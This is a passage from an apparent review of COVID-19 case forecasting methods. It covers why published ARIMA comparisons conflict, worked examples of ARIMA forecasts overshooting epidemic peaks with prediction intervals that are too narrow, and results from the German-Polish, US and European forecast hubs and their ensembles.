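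Sah, Surendiran and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting COVID-19 Pandemic Using Prophet, ARIMA, and Hybrid Stacked LSTM-GRU Models*, compared the three models on Indian data up to 12 December 2020. Prophet, a free program from Facebook, adds up a trend curve, weekly and yearly patterns and holiday effects. The stacked model, which they proposed, combines two kinds of neural network, an LSTM and its simpler relative, the gated recurrent unit (GRU). They ranked it first on RMSE and on R², the share of the variation that a model explains.

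They also conclude that India would probably approach 1,500,000 new cases a day within four weeks. At that rate, India would have 10.8 million new cases in about a week, which is the total Ahmad and colleagues give for the entire epidemic up to 1 February 2021. The forecast figure may be a typing error, but it was published 17 months after the data ended, when it would have been easy to check.

### Why the rankings conflict

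ARIMA did better than XGBoost in Bangladesh and an LSTM in Malaysia, but it did worse than a neural network in India and ranked nineteenth of twenty in the 15-day test in Peru. Some of this variation comes from real differences between the epidemics, but much of it comes from how researchers ran the comparisons.

Which model has the lowest error can depend on the error measure. Rahman and colleagues write that ARIMA had lower average errors than XGBoost for both cases and deaths. For deaths, only ARIMA's MAPE was lower, and only slightly (235.8% against 237.0%). XGBoost's forecasts were off by an average of 79 deaths a day, and ARIMA's by 92. In Peru's 30-day test, ARFIMA had the lowest RMSE of the single models and the ANN had the lowest MAPE. MAPE depends more on accuracy when counts are low and RMSE more on accuracy at the peak, so they can easily rank the same forecasts differently.

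The test dates matter even more. A model that extends the latest trend does well on a plateau, as in the United States in late April 2020, and badly when the curve turns, so its error in a single test window depends on when that window falls. Mahmud et al. acknowledge this weakness of their single split. The Bangladesh study used seven windows, and the same method's MAPE ranged from 21% to 549%, a spread far larger than the gap between the two methods. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point in one window in Malaysia means very little compared with that variation.

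The ARIMA models being compared also differed between papers. The Bangladesh study used an automatically selected model with a weekly pattern, the five-country comparison used one without a weekly pattern, and the Malaysian study used one with 13 weights and four differences. The neural networks varied just as much and were usually short of data. Mahmud et al. trained theirs on 180 days. Chakraborty and colleagues left advanced deep learning out of their comparison because they expected it to overfit series of about 200 days.

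Most of these papers propose a new method and use ARIMA as the baseline. Authors tend to spend more time tuning their own model, and a paper in which the new method loses is harder to publish, so the literature can favour hybrid models even if nobody cheats. Sah and colleagues call it common knowledge that hybrid models outperform single ones before presenting any results.

Finally, all of these comparisons were retrospective. The researchers knew the outcomes while they were choosing models, and they used counts that health agencies had already had time to correct. Forecasters in the middle of a wave have neither advantage. Testing how ARIMA compares under those conditions would require many teams to submit incidence forecasts, with intervals, before the outcomes were known, every week through several waves, as the forecast hubs began to arrange in 2020.

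## Why ARIMA forecasts run past the peak

ARIMA models forecast well while an epidemic's trend continues, but many European epidemics changed direction several times in the autumn of 2020. In Germany, cases rose steeply in October, levelled off in November under a partial lockdown and rose again in December. In Poland, they peaked in mid-November and then fell. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, collected weekly forecasts from thirteen teams over ten weeks of this period. Many of the forecasts, including the ensemble, were too high when the German curve flattened in early November.

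For comparison, the organisers ran an exponential smoothing model, a close relative of ARIMA. One week ahead, it missed Germany's weekly cases by 15,383 on average, while the baseline model, which repeats the last observed week, missed by 18,475. Two weeks ahead, the exponential smoothing model missed by 44,481 and the baseline by 32,690. In both Germany and Poland, extending the trend made forecasts more accurate than the baseline one week ahead but less accurate two weeks ahead.

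French hospital admissions show a similar pattern. Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, forecast admissions up to four weeks ahead from each of thirteen successive weeks between September and December 2020. One week ahead, an automatic ARIMA had a weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better) of 781, almost the same as the 782 for their own model, which uses a language model to estimate how people change their contacts. Averaged over all four weeks, their model scored 1,298, while the three statistical models, including ARIMA, scored between 3,047 and 4,148.

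### Why the forecast keeps its direction

Take an ARIMA(1,1,0) without a constant, fitted to the logarithms of weekly admissions. If $g_t$ is the growth rate in week t, the model is

$$g_t = \phi\, g_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

With future errors set to their average, zero, the growth rate forecast h weeks ahead is $\phi^h g_T$. In epidemics $\phi$ is usually positive, because weeks of growth tend to follow weeks of growth. A positive number raised to any power stays positive, so every growth rate in the forecast has the same sign as the last observed one. In counts, the forecast is

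$$\hat y_{T+h} = y_T\left(\frac{y_T}{y_{T-1}}\right)^{\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^h}$$

If admissions rose last week, the fraction is above 1, and because its exponent increases with h, each forecast is higher than the one before.

Suppose weekly admissions have been 400, 560 and 700, and $\phi$ is 0.8. Growth has slowed from 40% to 25%. The last growth rate on the log scale is 0.223, and the model multiplies it by $\phi$ each week, giving 0.179, 0.143, 0.114 and 0.091. The forecasts are therefore 837, 965, 1,082 and 1,186. If admissions are actually 770, 690, 540 and 390, the forecast is 9% too high in the first week and about three times the actual number in the fourth.

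At longer horizons, the exponent approaches $\phi/(1-\phi)$, which is 4 here, so the forecast levels off near 700 × 1.25⁴ = 1,709. This limit is very sensitive to $\phi$. It would be 875 if $\phi$ were 0.5 and 5,215 if $\phi$ were 0.9.

In *Forecasting an Integrated Autoregressive Process*, Pollock derives the same level by solving the model's difference equation. He compares the series to a particle in a thick fluid that is constantly knocked about by molecules. The forecast is the path the particle would follow if the knocks stopped, slowing down until it came to rest. After an epidemic peak, the curve falls, which in this comparison requires a knock in the opposite direction. The forecast includes no further knocks, so it levels off instead of falling.

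Repeating the forecast at later dates shows how the error changes. Suppose that admissions, last at 390, fall more slowly to 310 and then 290, before a new wave raises them to 330 and 430.

| Last observed week | Forecast, next four weeks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 700, a week before the peak | 837, 965, 1,082, 1,186 | 770, 690, 540, 390 |
| 770, the peak | 831, 883, 927, 964 | 690, 540, 390, 310 |
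| 690, a week after the peak | 632, 589, 557, 533 | 540, 390, 310, 290 |
| 390, three weeks after the peak | 301, 244, 207, 181 | 310, 290, 330, 430 |

At the peak, the model still predicts a rise, from 700 to 770. A week later it predicts a fall, but a much too gentle one. This is because the model damps the last change, whether up or down, while the actual fall is getting steeper. The forecasts become too low only near the trough. The last one starts from the steepest week of the fall and continues downwards while admissions rise again, so it ends at 181 when the actual figure is 430.

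A constant changes where the growth rate settles. According to R-bloggers' *Constants and ARIMA models in R*, the long-run forecast of a once-differenced model with a constant has a slope equal to the average of past changes. If most of the fitted data come from a rising curve, that average is positive and the forecast never levels off. With average log growth of 0.1 a week, the fourth forecast from 700 would be 1,397, instead of 1,186 without the constant.

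### Two differences, no differences and cycles

Differencing twice makes the overshoot worse. An ARIMA(0,2,0) on counts repeats the last change forever, so from 560 and 700 it forecasts 840, 980, 1,120 and 1,260. On logs it repeats the last growth rate and forecasts 875, 1,094, 1,367 and 1,709, which means it reaches in four weeks the ceiling that the ARIMA(1,1,0) only approaches in the long run. (These are differences of incidence, not of the cumulative totals that many of the national studies used.)

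Adding moving-average terms makes the slope an average over several recent changes, so the forecast is less sensitive to noise but slower to turn down after a peak. A week after the peak in the example, the last three changes are +140, +70 and −80. They average +43, so a model that weighted them equally would forecast a new rise from 690.

One type of ARIMA model, with two differences and a constant, does routinely forecast a peak. R-bloggers gives its long-run forecast as a quadratic curve, and on the log scale a negative constant produces a bell shape. In the example, growth slowed by 0.113 in the last week, and a model that assumes the same slowdown every week would forecast 781, 779, 693 and 550, which is close to the outcome. But two weeks later, after growth has dropped by 0.205 in one week, the same method forecasts 504, 300, 145 and 57, while admissions go to 540, 390, 310 and 290.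 The auto.arima function leaves out the constant when d is 2 because a quadratic forecast can reach extreme values so quickly.

Without any differencing, the model is stationary and always forecasts a return to the average. Suppose the average is 300 admissions a week and $\phi$ is again 0.8. From 700, the forecasts are 620, 556, 505 and 464, which are much more accurate than those of the ARIMA(1,1,0) from the second week on. But the model forecasts a fall from any count above 300 and a rise from any count below it. At the start of the wave, with 400 admissions, it would have predicted 380, 364, 351 and 341, while the actual counts were 560, 700, 770 and 690. The forecasts depend on the average, which for COVID-19 changed with every wave added to the data.

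An autoregressive model with two lags can produce cycles. Fitted to growth rates, it is

$$g_t = \phi_1 g_{t-1} + \phi_2 g_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$$

If $\phi_1^2 + 4\phi_2$ is negative, the forecast growth rates swing above and below zero, and the swings get smaller over time. With $\phi_1$ = 1.5 and $\phi_2$ = −0.8, one full cycle takes about 11 weeks. After growth drops from 40% to 25%, this model's forecasts from 700 are 747, 690, 580 and 478, which puts the peak in the next week.

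This works only if the new wave has the same rhythm as the waves in the data. If growth had stayed at 25% for another two weeks, admissions would have reached 1,094 and the forecast for that week would have been 690. COVID-19 waves did not come at regular intervals. US hospital admissions peaked in July 2020, January 2021, around the start of September 2021 and in January 2022, roughly six, eight and four and a half months apart. During the first wave, there was no earlier cycle to fit the model to.

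### Intervals estimated in calm weeks

A forecast that runs past the peak would do less damage if its prediction interval included the fall. The interval usually misses the fall because the software estimates the size of the random errors from the weeks used to fit the model, and most of those weeks are not turning points.

Say the ARIMA(1,1,0) comes from a quiet period in which weekly growth rates missed the model's value by 0.05 on average (one standard deviation), or about 5%. The 95% intervals then look like this:

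| Weeks ahead | Forecast | 95% prediction interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 837 | 759 to 923 | 770 |
| 2 | 965 | 789 to 1,181 | 690 |
| 3 | 1,082 | 791 to 1,480 | 540 |
| 4 | 1,186 | 774 to 1,816 | 390 |

Only the first outcome falls inside the interval. The errors in weekly growth behind this curve were −0.08, −0.19, −0.16 and −0.13, all negative and mostly around three times the usual size. The interval formula assumes that errors are independent, so a large negative error is as likely to be followed by a positive one as by another negative one, but a peak produces several negative errors in a row.

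For the interval to reach down to 390 in the fourth week, the standard deviation would have to be 0.13. The upper end would then be about 3,600, making the range too wide to be much use to a hospital.

Overly narrow prediction intervals are an old problem that has little to do with epidemics in particular. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, attributes them to forecasts of new data often being less accurate than the fit to old data would suggest. Rob Hyndman's *Prediction intervals too narrow*, on R-bloggers, reports that 95% intervals from exponential smoothing models covered only 71% to 87% of later outcomes. In the French test, the 95% intervals of Mao and colleagues' comparison methods covered between 71% and 83%. Hyndman's figures come from ordinary forecasting data, yet the two ranges are close, so much of the shortfall in France might have occurred without an epidemic turning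 point.

### What the counts leave out

Something has to push the growth rate below zero, and a series of past admissions contains none of the usual causes.

In the textbook explanation, an epidemic peaks because the number of susceptible people falls. If each infected person would infect 1.5 others when nobody is immune, then once a third of the population is immune the average drops to 1, and incidence stops rising. A mechanistic transmission model tracks the immune share, but an ARIMA has no term for it. Gibson and colleagues think this may give mechanistic models an advantage at peaks, especially with a new pathogen, and their remedy is to add depletion of susceptible people to an ARIMA's forecasts. In 2020, however, most populations were far from that level of immunity, and the autumn waves turned mainly because governments restricted contacts and people became more careful.

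Restrictions can reverse a rise in cases or admissions within weeks, and a forecaster who does not know about them in advance will overshoot with almost any model. The model of Mao and colleagues takes current policy as an input and holds it fixed. Its largest errors came from forecasts made in the weeks of 12 and 26 October 2020, just before or during the introduction of France's second lockdown, when it assumed 1.51 and 1.38 times as many contacts as their later reconstruction gave. Its language models were presumably trained on text about the lockdown, so a test on 2020 data is less clean than a real forecast, but these errors suggest they made little use of that information.

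*National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022) describes the Polish wave that peaked in the week ending 3 April 2021. Most models and the ensemble predicted a continued rise, but two Polish teams with detailed simulations predicted the peak. They said afterwards that they had expected the tighter rules of 27 March and perhaps a seasonal effect. Germany's wave peaked later that spring, and many models overshot the peak. New federal restrictions came too late to explain it on their own, and its causes remain unclear.

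People's behaviour is harder to predict than the law. Manrubia's *The Uncertain Future in How a Virus Spreads* describes how a University of Illinois team built a transmission model with 22 parameters, but its forecasts failed when students who had tested positive went to parties and classes.

New variants cause the opposite error, where the model forecasts a continued fall but cases rise. Suppose an old variant causes 900 cases a week and is shrinking by 20% a week, while a new one causes 50 and is growing by 40%. The weekly totals are 950, 790, 674 and 598. An ARIMA(1,1,0) with $\phi$ = 0.8 on the logarithms of these totals forecasts about 451 cases four weeks later. The actual total that week is 716, with 527 cases from the new variant and 189 from the old one. Sequencing at the time of the forecast would have shown that the new variant already made up 23% of cases, but the totals show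 only a fall that is slowing a little.

This happened in Germany in February 2021, when the Alpha variant was replacing the original virus. Most of the models in the study of early 2021 reacted only after the rise appeared in the case counts at the end of the month. Two teams added the new variant to their models on 1 March, and one team's forecasts went from the most optimistic of all to the most pessimistic. Another model, which extrapolated growth county by county, predicted a change of trend on 15 February, possibly because cases were already rising in a few states. It had also predicted turns earlier in the decline that did not happen.

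### Signals that arrive late

The counts also lag behind changes in transmission. People who enter hospital today mostly caught the virus a week or two ago, so transmission has already been falling for some time when admissions peak.

Smoothing the data adds to the delay. In the worked example, admissions fall from 770 to 690 in the week after the peak. Averaging over two weeks turns 700, 770 and 690 into 630, 735 and 730, which shrinks that fall from 80 to 5. From the averaged values, the ARIMA(1,1,0) forecasts 726 for the next week and 718 three weeks after that. Actual admissions in those weeks are 540 and 290.

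Late reporting can distort the curve in either direction. Missing reports happen to reduce the overshoot during a rise, but they exaggerate the fall during a decline. They can also create a false peak. If only 90% of the 770 admissions have been reported by forecast day, the count is 693, slightly below the previous week's 700. Backlogs inflate the count when they are added. On 24 November 2020, just after the peak, Poland added 22,000 cases from earlier weeks to its record. Two Polish teams allowed for this in their forecasts, but the others did not.

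Even a method designed to find turning points needs several days to confirm one. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* applied a model that combines several S-shaped growth curves to Toronto's two-phase SARS outbreak in 2003. The method could detect three turning points ten, five and seven days after they occurred.

### Peaks are hard for every method

One could defend ARIMA by arguing that no model can predict a peak in advance. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) argue this in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic* using a transmission model, a type of model meant to represent how epidemics peak.

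Their model adds confinement to the standard division of a population into susceptible, infected and removed people. Susceptible people enter confinement at a daily rate q and leave it at a rate p, either because they have essential jobs or because they break the rules. If $R_0$ is the average number of people each infected person infects at the start, confinement eventually reduces it to

$$R_0^*(\infty) = R_0\,\frac{p}{p+q}$$

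If confinement lowers the reproduction number below 1, the epidemic peaks and shrinks. If the number stays above 1, cases keep growing exponentially, but more slowly, until too few susceptible people remain to sustain the growth. The curve bends when confinement begins in both cases, so the slowdown people were watching for in March 2020 did not show which was happening.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the national lockdown. The model fit past data well, but the 95% range of its forecast included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. It gave only a 26% chance that the measures would produce a peak and a 74% chance that they would merely slow the epidemic. Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March, and the number of active cases peaked around 18 April. Even with data up to 9 May, three weeks after the peak,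 the model's estimates of when active cases would drop below 1,000 were spread over about three months.

To test whether poor data were to blame, they generated perfect data from the model itself, with parameters for which confinement fails ($R_0^*(\infty)$ is about 2), and fitted the model to the growth phase. The predictions still varied widely. This result is weaker than the Spanish one about the epidemic's direction, because the fit gave a 97% probability to the correct outcome and only 3% to the epidemic being under control. But the size and timing of the wave remained uncertain, and more data did not always help.

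In the Physics World article *Public should be informed of uncertainties in model predictions of COVID-19 spread*, the epidemiologist Samir Bhatt said that inherent unpredictability was not a new finding, though he saw value in drawing attention to the uncertainty. An earlier theoretical paper, *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, found that even with perfect knowledge of the average rates, the final size of an outbreak is highly uncertain unless control is very effective. That uncertainty comes from chance in who infects whom, which matters most in small outbreaks. With hundreds of admissions a week, sensitivity to the growth rate is the larger problem.

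Upturns are no easier to forecast than peaks. *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (2025) tested a transmission model, a statistical model of self-exciting events and a combination of the two just before a sharp rise in infections. None of them predicted the rise, because the data contained no early sign of it.

For these reasons, an ARIMA can't be expected to predict the date of the peak, but it should still give realistic odds of a decline. Castro and colleagues conclude that forecasters can still give probabilities for different outcomes, and their model, despite its uncertainty, gave a real chance to both a peak and further growth. In the worked example, the ARIMA(1,1,0) with errors from a calm period gives less than a 1% chance that admissions will be below 700 four weeks later. With errors of 0.13, large enough for its interval to include what happened, the chance would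 be about 18%, though the central forecast would still be 1,186.

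## Real-time tests of case forecasts, 2020 to 2022

A fair test of forecasts requires that they were made before the outcome was known. Forecast hubs ask many teams for forecasts in one format, store each one publicly with its date, and score them all once the counts arrive. The idea came from climate modelling, and epidemiologists had already used it for dengue and influenza, according to *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023). The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected death forecasts from April 2020 and case forecasts from July. A hub for Germany and Poland opened in June 2020, and a European one for 32 countries opened in March 2021.

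### What the hubs changed

The hubs avoided most of the weaknesses of the national ARIMA studies. Teams submitted forecasts before the outcomes were known, so they could not test a model on the same days they used to fit it. In the German and Polish hub, teams worked with data up to Monday and had to submit by Tuesday at 3 p.m. They used the counts as first reported, including errors that health agencies would later correct.

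Teams also had to state their uncertainty as quantiles, which are values that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, for example, enclose a 95% interval. The German-Polish and European hubs asked for 23 quantiles, while the US hub asked for seven for cases. Every hub scored its teams against the same kind of baseline model.

Bracher and colleagues evaluated forecasts for Germany and Poland. On 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts came in, they deposited a protocol that fixed how they would score the forecasts. If a team skipped a week, it received the worst score that any other model got that week, so teams had no incentive to skip difficult weeks.

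The hubs also combined the forecasts into an ensemble, usually by taking the median of the teams' values at each quantile. If three teams put the 97.5% quantile for next week at 900, 1,000 and 4,000 cases, the median is 1,000, while the mean is 1,967 because of the one extreme forecast.

### Germany and Poland, October 2020 to April 2021

The first part of the German and Polish study ran from 12 October to 19 December 2020 with thirteen teams, and the second ran from 11 January to 29 March 2021 with fourteen teams and fifteen models. Most teams used transmission models or projected the current growth rate. One entry averaged the forecasts of experts and laypeople, who each set a median and a width in a web app. No team entered an ARIMA model.

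The closest model to an ARIMA was the exponential smoothing model that the organisers ran for comparison. They also ran a simple extrapolation rule. If cases had kept rising or kept falling over the last three observations, the rule repeated the latest weekly growth rate. Otherwise, it predicted no change. The table gives the WIS of these two models and of the median ensemble, each divided by the baseline's WIS.

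| Country and period | Weeks ahead | Exponential smoothing | Extrapolation rule | Median ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Oct–Dec 2020 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Germany, Oct–Dec 2020 | 2 | 1.12 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Poland, Oct–Dec 2020 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Poland, Oct–Dec 2020 | 2 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Germany, Jan–Apr 2021 | 1 | 1.29 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Germany, Jan–Apr 2021 | 2 | 1.27 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
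| Poland, Jan–Apr 2021 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Poland, Jan–Apr 2021 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

The fitted exponential smoothing model performed worse than the extrapolation rule in seven of the eight rows. In Germany in early 2021, it performed worse than the baseline even for forecasts one week ahead.

Teams did much better in early 2021 than in autumn 2020, when almost none clearly beat the baseline more than one or two weeks ahead. Bracher and colleagues attribute this to how cases moved in the two periods. German cases were flat for about half of the autumn study, which suits a model that always predicts no change. In early 2021 governments changed their restrictions less often, and cases rose or fell for long stretches, so almost any method that continued the trend did well. Even then, the ensemble was only slightly better than the extrapolation rule for German cases.

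The ensemble's lead also shrank at longer horizons. Over the two periods combined, it did not beat the baseline for cases three and four weeks ahead. Four weeks ahead, its 95% intervals contained the outcome 13 out of 19 times in Germany and 10 out of 19 in Poland. Its death forecasts did much better at these horizons, because people who die of COVID-19 usually appear in the case counts weeks earlier.

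Forecasts missed by the most when the trend changed. The county-by-county model predicted Germany's upturn in February 2021, after earlier false alarms, but over all twelve weeks its weighted interval score (WIS) for German cases was 56% worse than the baseline's one week ahead and 49% worse two weeks ahead. Its 95% intervals contained at most a quarter of the outcomes. The model would look best if only the upturn were scored, which Bracher and colleagues relate to the "forecaster's dilemma", in which testing only at turning points favours models that always predict change.

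The Polish peak in the spring of 2021 is a better example of foresight. The two teams that predicted it used microsimulations, which simulate individual people and how they infect each other. MOCOS built its population from census data and included testing, contact tracing and quarantine. ICM assigned its simulated people to specific locations and let them travel between cities. Both teams expected tighter rules and used experience with earlier restrictions in Poland to estimate their effect.

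Two weeks ahead, MOCOS had a WIS of 11,380 for Polish cases, compared with 16,241 for the ensemble and 22,709 for the baseline. ICM scored 18,098, but it was given the worst score for the weeks it missed. In the autumn, however, MOCOS had been no better than the ensemble two weeks ahead, and its 95% intervals had contained only three of nine outcomes. The teams' success in the spring shows that a detailed model can predict a peak if the modellers know a restriction is coming, but the evidence comes from a single event.

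### The US forecasts

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases from 24 teams, made between July 2020 and December 2021. Of these, 97% were for individual counties, about 280,000 were for states and territories, and about 5,000 were for the whole country.

Seven of 22 models had a better relative WIS than the baseline at state level, and eleven did nationally. These counts do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that most case forecasts beat the baseline. Six models, including the hub's own ensemble, beat the baseline at both levels, and none of them was an ARIMA model.

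Only the hub ensemble and LNQ-ens1 did at least as well as the baseline in every state. LNQ-ens1 combined three machine-learning models, and its team adjusted the weights by hand each week. It had the best scores overall and was the only model whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at every geographic level. But the team stopped submitting in June 2021, so its forecasts don't cover the Delta or Omicron waves.

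Most of the other models were overconfident. One model's 95% intervals contained as few as 23% of outcomes, and no model's 50% intervals contained more than 36%. Poor data doesn't seem to explain this, because the results hardly changed when Lopez and colleagues excluded the 17% of weeks whose counts agencies later revised, or when they excluded outliers.

Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, reached a similar conclusion with a cruder measure, the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of forecasts four weeks ahead. About two-thirds of the models did worse than assuming no change in cases, and one-third did worse than extending a linear trend. No type of model was consistently the best across waves.

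Ranking models by MAPE can easily mislead. The top model had a MAPE of 5%, while the next best had 31%. But the top model's forecasts covered only a short period, in which cases never changed direction, and its team stopped submitting after the second of the study's four waves.

### Rises, peaks and falls

To see when forecasts failed, Lopez and colleagues used estimates of $R_t$, the reproduction number at a given time, to sort the weeks in each state into four phases. A week was increasing if the probability that $R_t$ was above 1 was at least 90%, and decreasing if the probability that it was below 1 was at least 90%. Uncertain weeks between a rise and a fall were a peak, and those between a fall and a rise were a nadir, or trough. If a rise paused and then resumed, the weeks in between counted as part of the rise.

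Forecasts did worst while cases were changing fast. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the forecasts' 95% prediction intervals. Most teams predicted too few cases during rises and too many during falls. Forecasts scored better at peaks and troughs.

Extrapolation works poorly at peaks, and the scoring method partly explains why forecasts still scored relatively well there. Lopez and colleagues adjusted for the number of cases and compared each team's score in a phase with the baseline's average over all phases. Cases change little around a peak, so a forecast that is slightly too high or too low has little effect on the score. When a model keeps extending a rise that has ended, the large errors that follow fall in weeks that count as part of the decline.

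Surprisingly, the baseline also beat most teams during rises and falls, when its flat forecast is bound to be wrong, because its intervals were wider. Suppose a state had 1,000 cases last week and will have 1,600 in the week being forecast. A team predicts 1,200 with a 95% interval from 1,100 to 1,300, and the baseline predicts 1,000 with an interval from 300 to 1,700. The team predicts the right direction and has the closer median. But if WIS is computed from only the median and that interval, the team scores 337, worse than the baseline's 223, because the outcome lies far outside the team's interval.

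Lopez and colleagues also checked whether forecasts pointed in the right direction. They called a forecast "increasing" if the lower end of its 50% interval was above the last known count, meaning the forecasting team gave at least a 75% chance of a rise. Most forecasts did not predict a rise or a decline with that much confidence. "Increasing" forecasts were most common for weeks at a peak, even more than for weeks in the middle of a rise. Forecasts of a decline were common for weeks in a trough.

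They read this as teams predicting further growth instead of a peak. That may be too harsh, because the phase describes the week being forecast, while the direction is relative to the last week observed. If weekly counts run 400, 560, 700, 770 and 690, a forecast made after the 560 for two weeks later should predict an increase, even though that week is the peak. Most teams also predicted too few cases at peaks, although several predicted too many. The "increasing" label therefore covers both forecasts that wrongly predicted growth past the peak and forecasts that correctly predicted higher counts.

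The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began posting the ensemble's case forecasts on its website on 6 August 2020. By that November, the ensemble's 95% intervals for one week ahead were missing more than half of the state outcomes. The organisers of the US hub later suspended the ensemble's case forecasts beyond one week for a time.

In December 2021, as Omicron spread, the CDC stopped posting case forecasts. The last set had the worst WIS of the period, and in most places the reported cases were outside the 95% interval at every horizon from one to four weeks.

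Cases are harder to forecast than deaths because few other data change before cases do. The time between an infected person's first symptoms and those of the person they infect is usually under a week, as Sherratt and colleagues note, so a four-week forecast spans at least four rounds of infection. If a model's reproduction number is 10% too high in every round, its forecast is 46% too high after four rounds.

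### Combining the forecasts

The European hub provided the strongest evidence that ensembles improve forecasts. Over the year to 7 March 2022, Sherratt and colleagues collected forecasts from 48 models and compared 29 of them with the hub's ensemble. For cases, the ensemble beat 83% of the individual models' scores. Across cases and deaths, its median relative weighted interval score was 0.71, while the typical individual model scored 1.04, slightly worse than the baseline.

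The ensemble's relative weighted interval score for cases rose from 0.62 one week ahead to 0.90 four weeks ahead. Its intervals had about the right coverage at one week but were too narrow after that. Like the other models, it was also less accurate when new variants arrived.

The benefit depends partly on how the forecasts are combined. The European hub averaged them until July 2021, then switched to the median because a few very unusual forecasts had made the ensemble's intervals extremely wide. Sherratt and colleagues recomputed both versions for the whole year. For cases, the two were about equally good up to two weeks ahead, but at four weeks the median scored 0.78 and the average 1.12.

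Giving more weight to models with a good recent record rarely improved ensemble forecasts. It brought no clear gain in Germany and Poland, and the weighted US ensemble did not beat the plain median.

Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, used the European forecasts for five countries to test how the number and type of models affect an ensemble's performance. They built every possible ensemble of each size from the models with enough submitted forecasts. Scores improved most as ensembles grew from two to four members, then improved slowly or stopped improving. With few exceptions, ensembles of four or more beat the baseline. Ensembles that mixed statistical models with transmission models were not clearly better than ensembles of one type.

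Becker and colleagues then tried using only the models that had done best over the previous four weeks. This gave no consistent advantage over using all of them, possibly because a model that does well in one stretch of an epidemic may not do well in the next. They advise hub organisers to collect about four to six models and take an unweighted median. Their pool was small and contained no clearly terrible models, which limits the advice, but it means a plain ARIMA can be worth including even if it is not the best model on its own.

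Ensembles do not remove the delay at the peak. *Predicting COVID-19 and Respiratory Illness* (Bova, McGee and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2022–23 season of a forecasting challenge run by the US military's health surveillance division. The challenge had three ensembles. One averaged time-series and machine-learning models, including ARIMA, another averaged the best three of those models, and the last averaged regression models for counts. They forecast five series, including cases among military patients and civilians, and clinic visits.

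The ensembles mostly followed the data rather than anticipating it. Their two-week-ahead forecasts put the peak two to six weeks late in 13 of the 15 combinations of ensemble and series, and exactly two weeks late in ten of them. The baseline model's peak would also be exactly two weeks late, because its two-week-ahead forecasts copy the observed curve shifted by two weeks.

They also predicted peaks that were too high. Military cases peaked at 11.6 per 100,000 people a day, but the ensemble of the best three models predicted a peak of 64.6. The count regressions came closest with 16.7, and they predicted the correct peak week for two of the five series. The overshoot may be partly due to the previous season, when military cases peaked at 216.7.

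Data arrived late and forecasts took time to prepare, so military leaders received the forecasts nearly a week after the last observation, when the one-week-ahead forecast was almost useless.

### How the ARIMA entries did

Most of the failures above are common to case forecasting in general. Transmission, machine-learning and growth-rate models also missed turning points, and most of them had intervals that were too narrow. The military results cannot be attributed to ARIMA either, because Bova and colleagues report peaks only for the ensembles.

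A few teams entered ARIMA models in the hubs. Chharia and colleagues list SigSci-TS, a US hub model that used ARIMA to forecast cases and then predicted deaths from earlier cases. They also list CEID-Walk, a random walk, which is the same as ARIMA(0,1,0).

The clearest scores come from the European hub, where *Learning from the past* (Morel, Morel and Alvarez, 2023) compared its own method with other entries between August 2022 and March 2023. Two of those entries were ARIMA models fitted to weekly data. The MUNI-ARIMA team transformed the series before fitting the model and used a program to detect outliers, so that a backlog of late reports would not look like a sudden rise. The other entry, epiforecasts-weeklygrowth, was a Bayesian ARIMA. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for its weights and narrows it as data come in, so its forecast intervals can include uncertainty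 about the weights.

EpiLearn, the method of Morel and colleagues, searches 27,418 stretches of past epidemic curves from 61 countries and regions for the 121 most similar to the country's last four weeks, and uses the median of what followed them as its forecast. It does not fit an equation to the country's own curve. The table shows the relative WIS of the four most relevant entries.

| Weeks ahead | MUNI-ARIMA | epiforecasts-weeklygrowth | EpiLearn | Hub ensemble |
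|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 4.34 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 4.29 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 2.10 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 2.61 | 1.08 | 1.11 |

One of the two ARIMA models ranked near the top of the comparison and the other near the bottom, which suggests that model type alone is a poor guide to forecast accuracy. MUNI-ARIMA beat the baseline at every horizon. It ranked third of seven entries at one week, behind EpiLearn and the ensemble, and first of six at four weeks, when it was the only one to beat the baseline. The WIS of epiforecasts-weeklygrowth was two to four times the baseline's, even though its 95% intervals contained 96% to 98% of outcomes. Its central forecasts were far off, and its 50% intervals were too wide, containing about 70% of outcomes.

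Other models' performance also differed between comparisons. USC-SIkJalpha was one of the six models that beat the baseline at both levels in the United States, but its WIS in this European comparison was two to five times the baseline's.

MUNI-ARIMA's advantage over the baseline came almost entirely from its prediction intervals. Its mean absolute error was within 2% of the baseline's at one to three weeks and 5% lower at four weeks, so its central forecast was hardly better than repeating the last count. Its 95% intervals contained 95% to 96% of the outcomes, while the baseline's were too wide and contained more than 99%.

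That is unusually good for an ARIMA model. By August 2022 the team had more than two years of data covering several waves, so the model's estimated errors probably included some from turning points. The exponential smoothing model in Germany had less history to fit in early 2021, and its 95% intervals contained only 9 of 12 outcomes one week ahead and 8 of 12 two weeks ahead.

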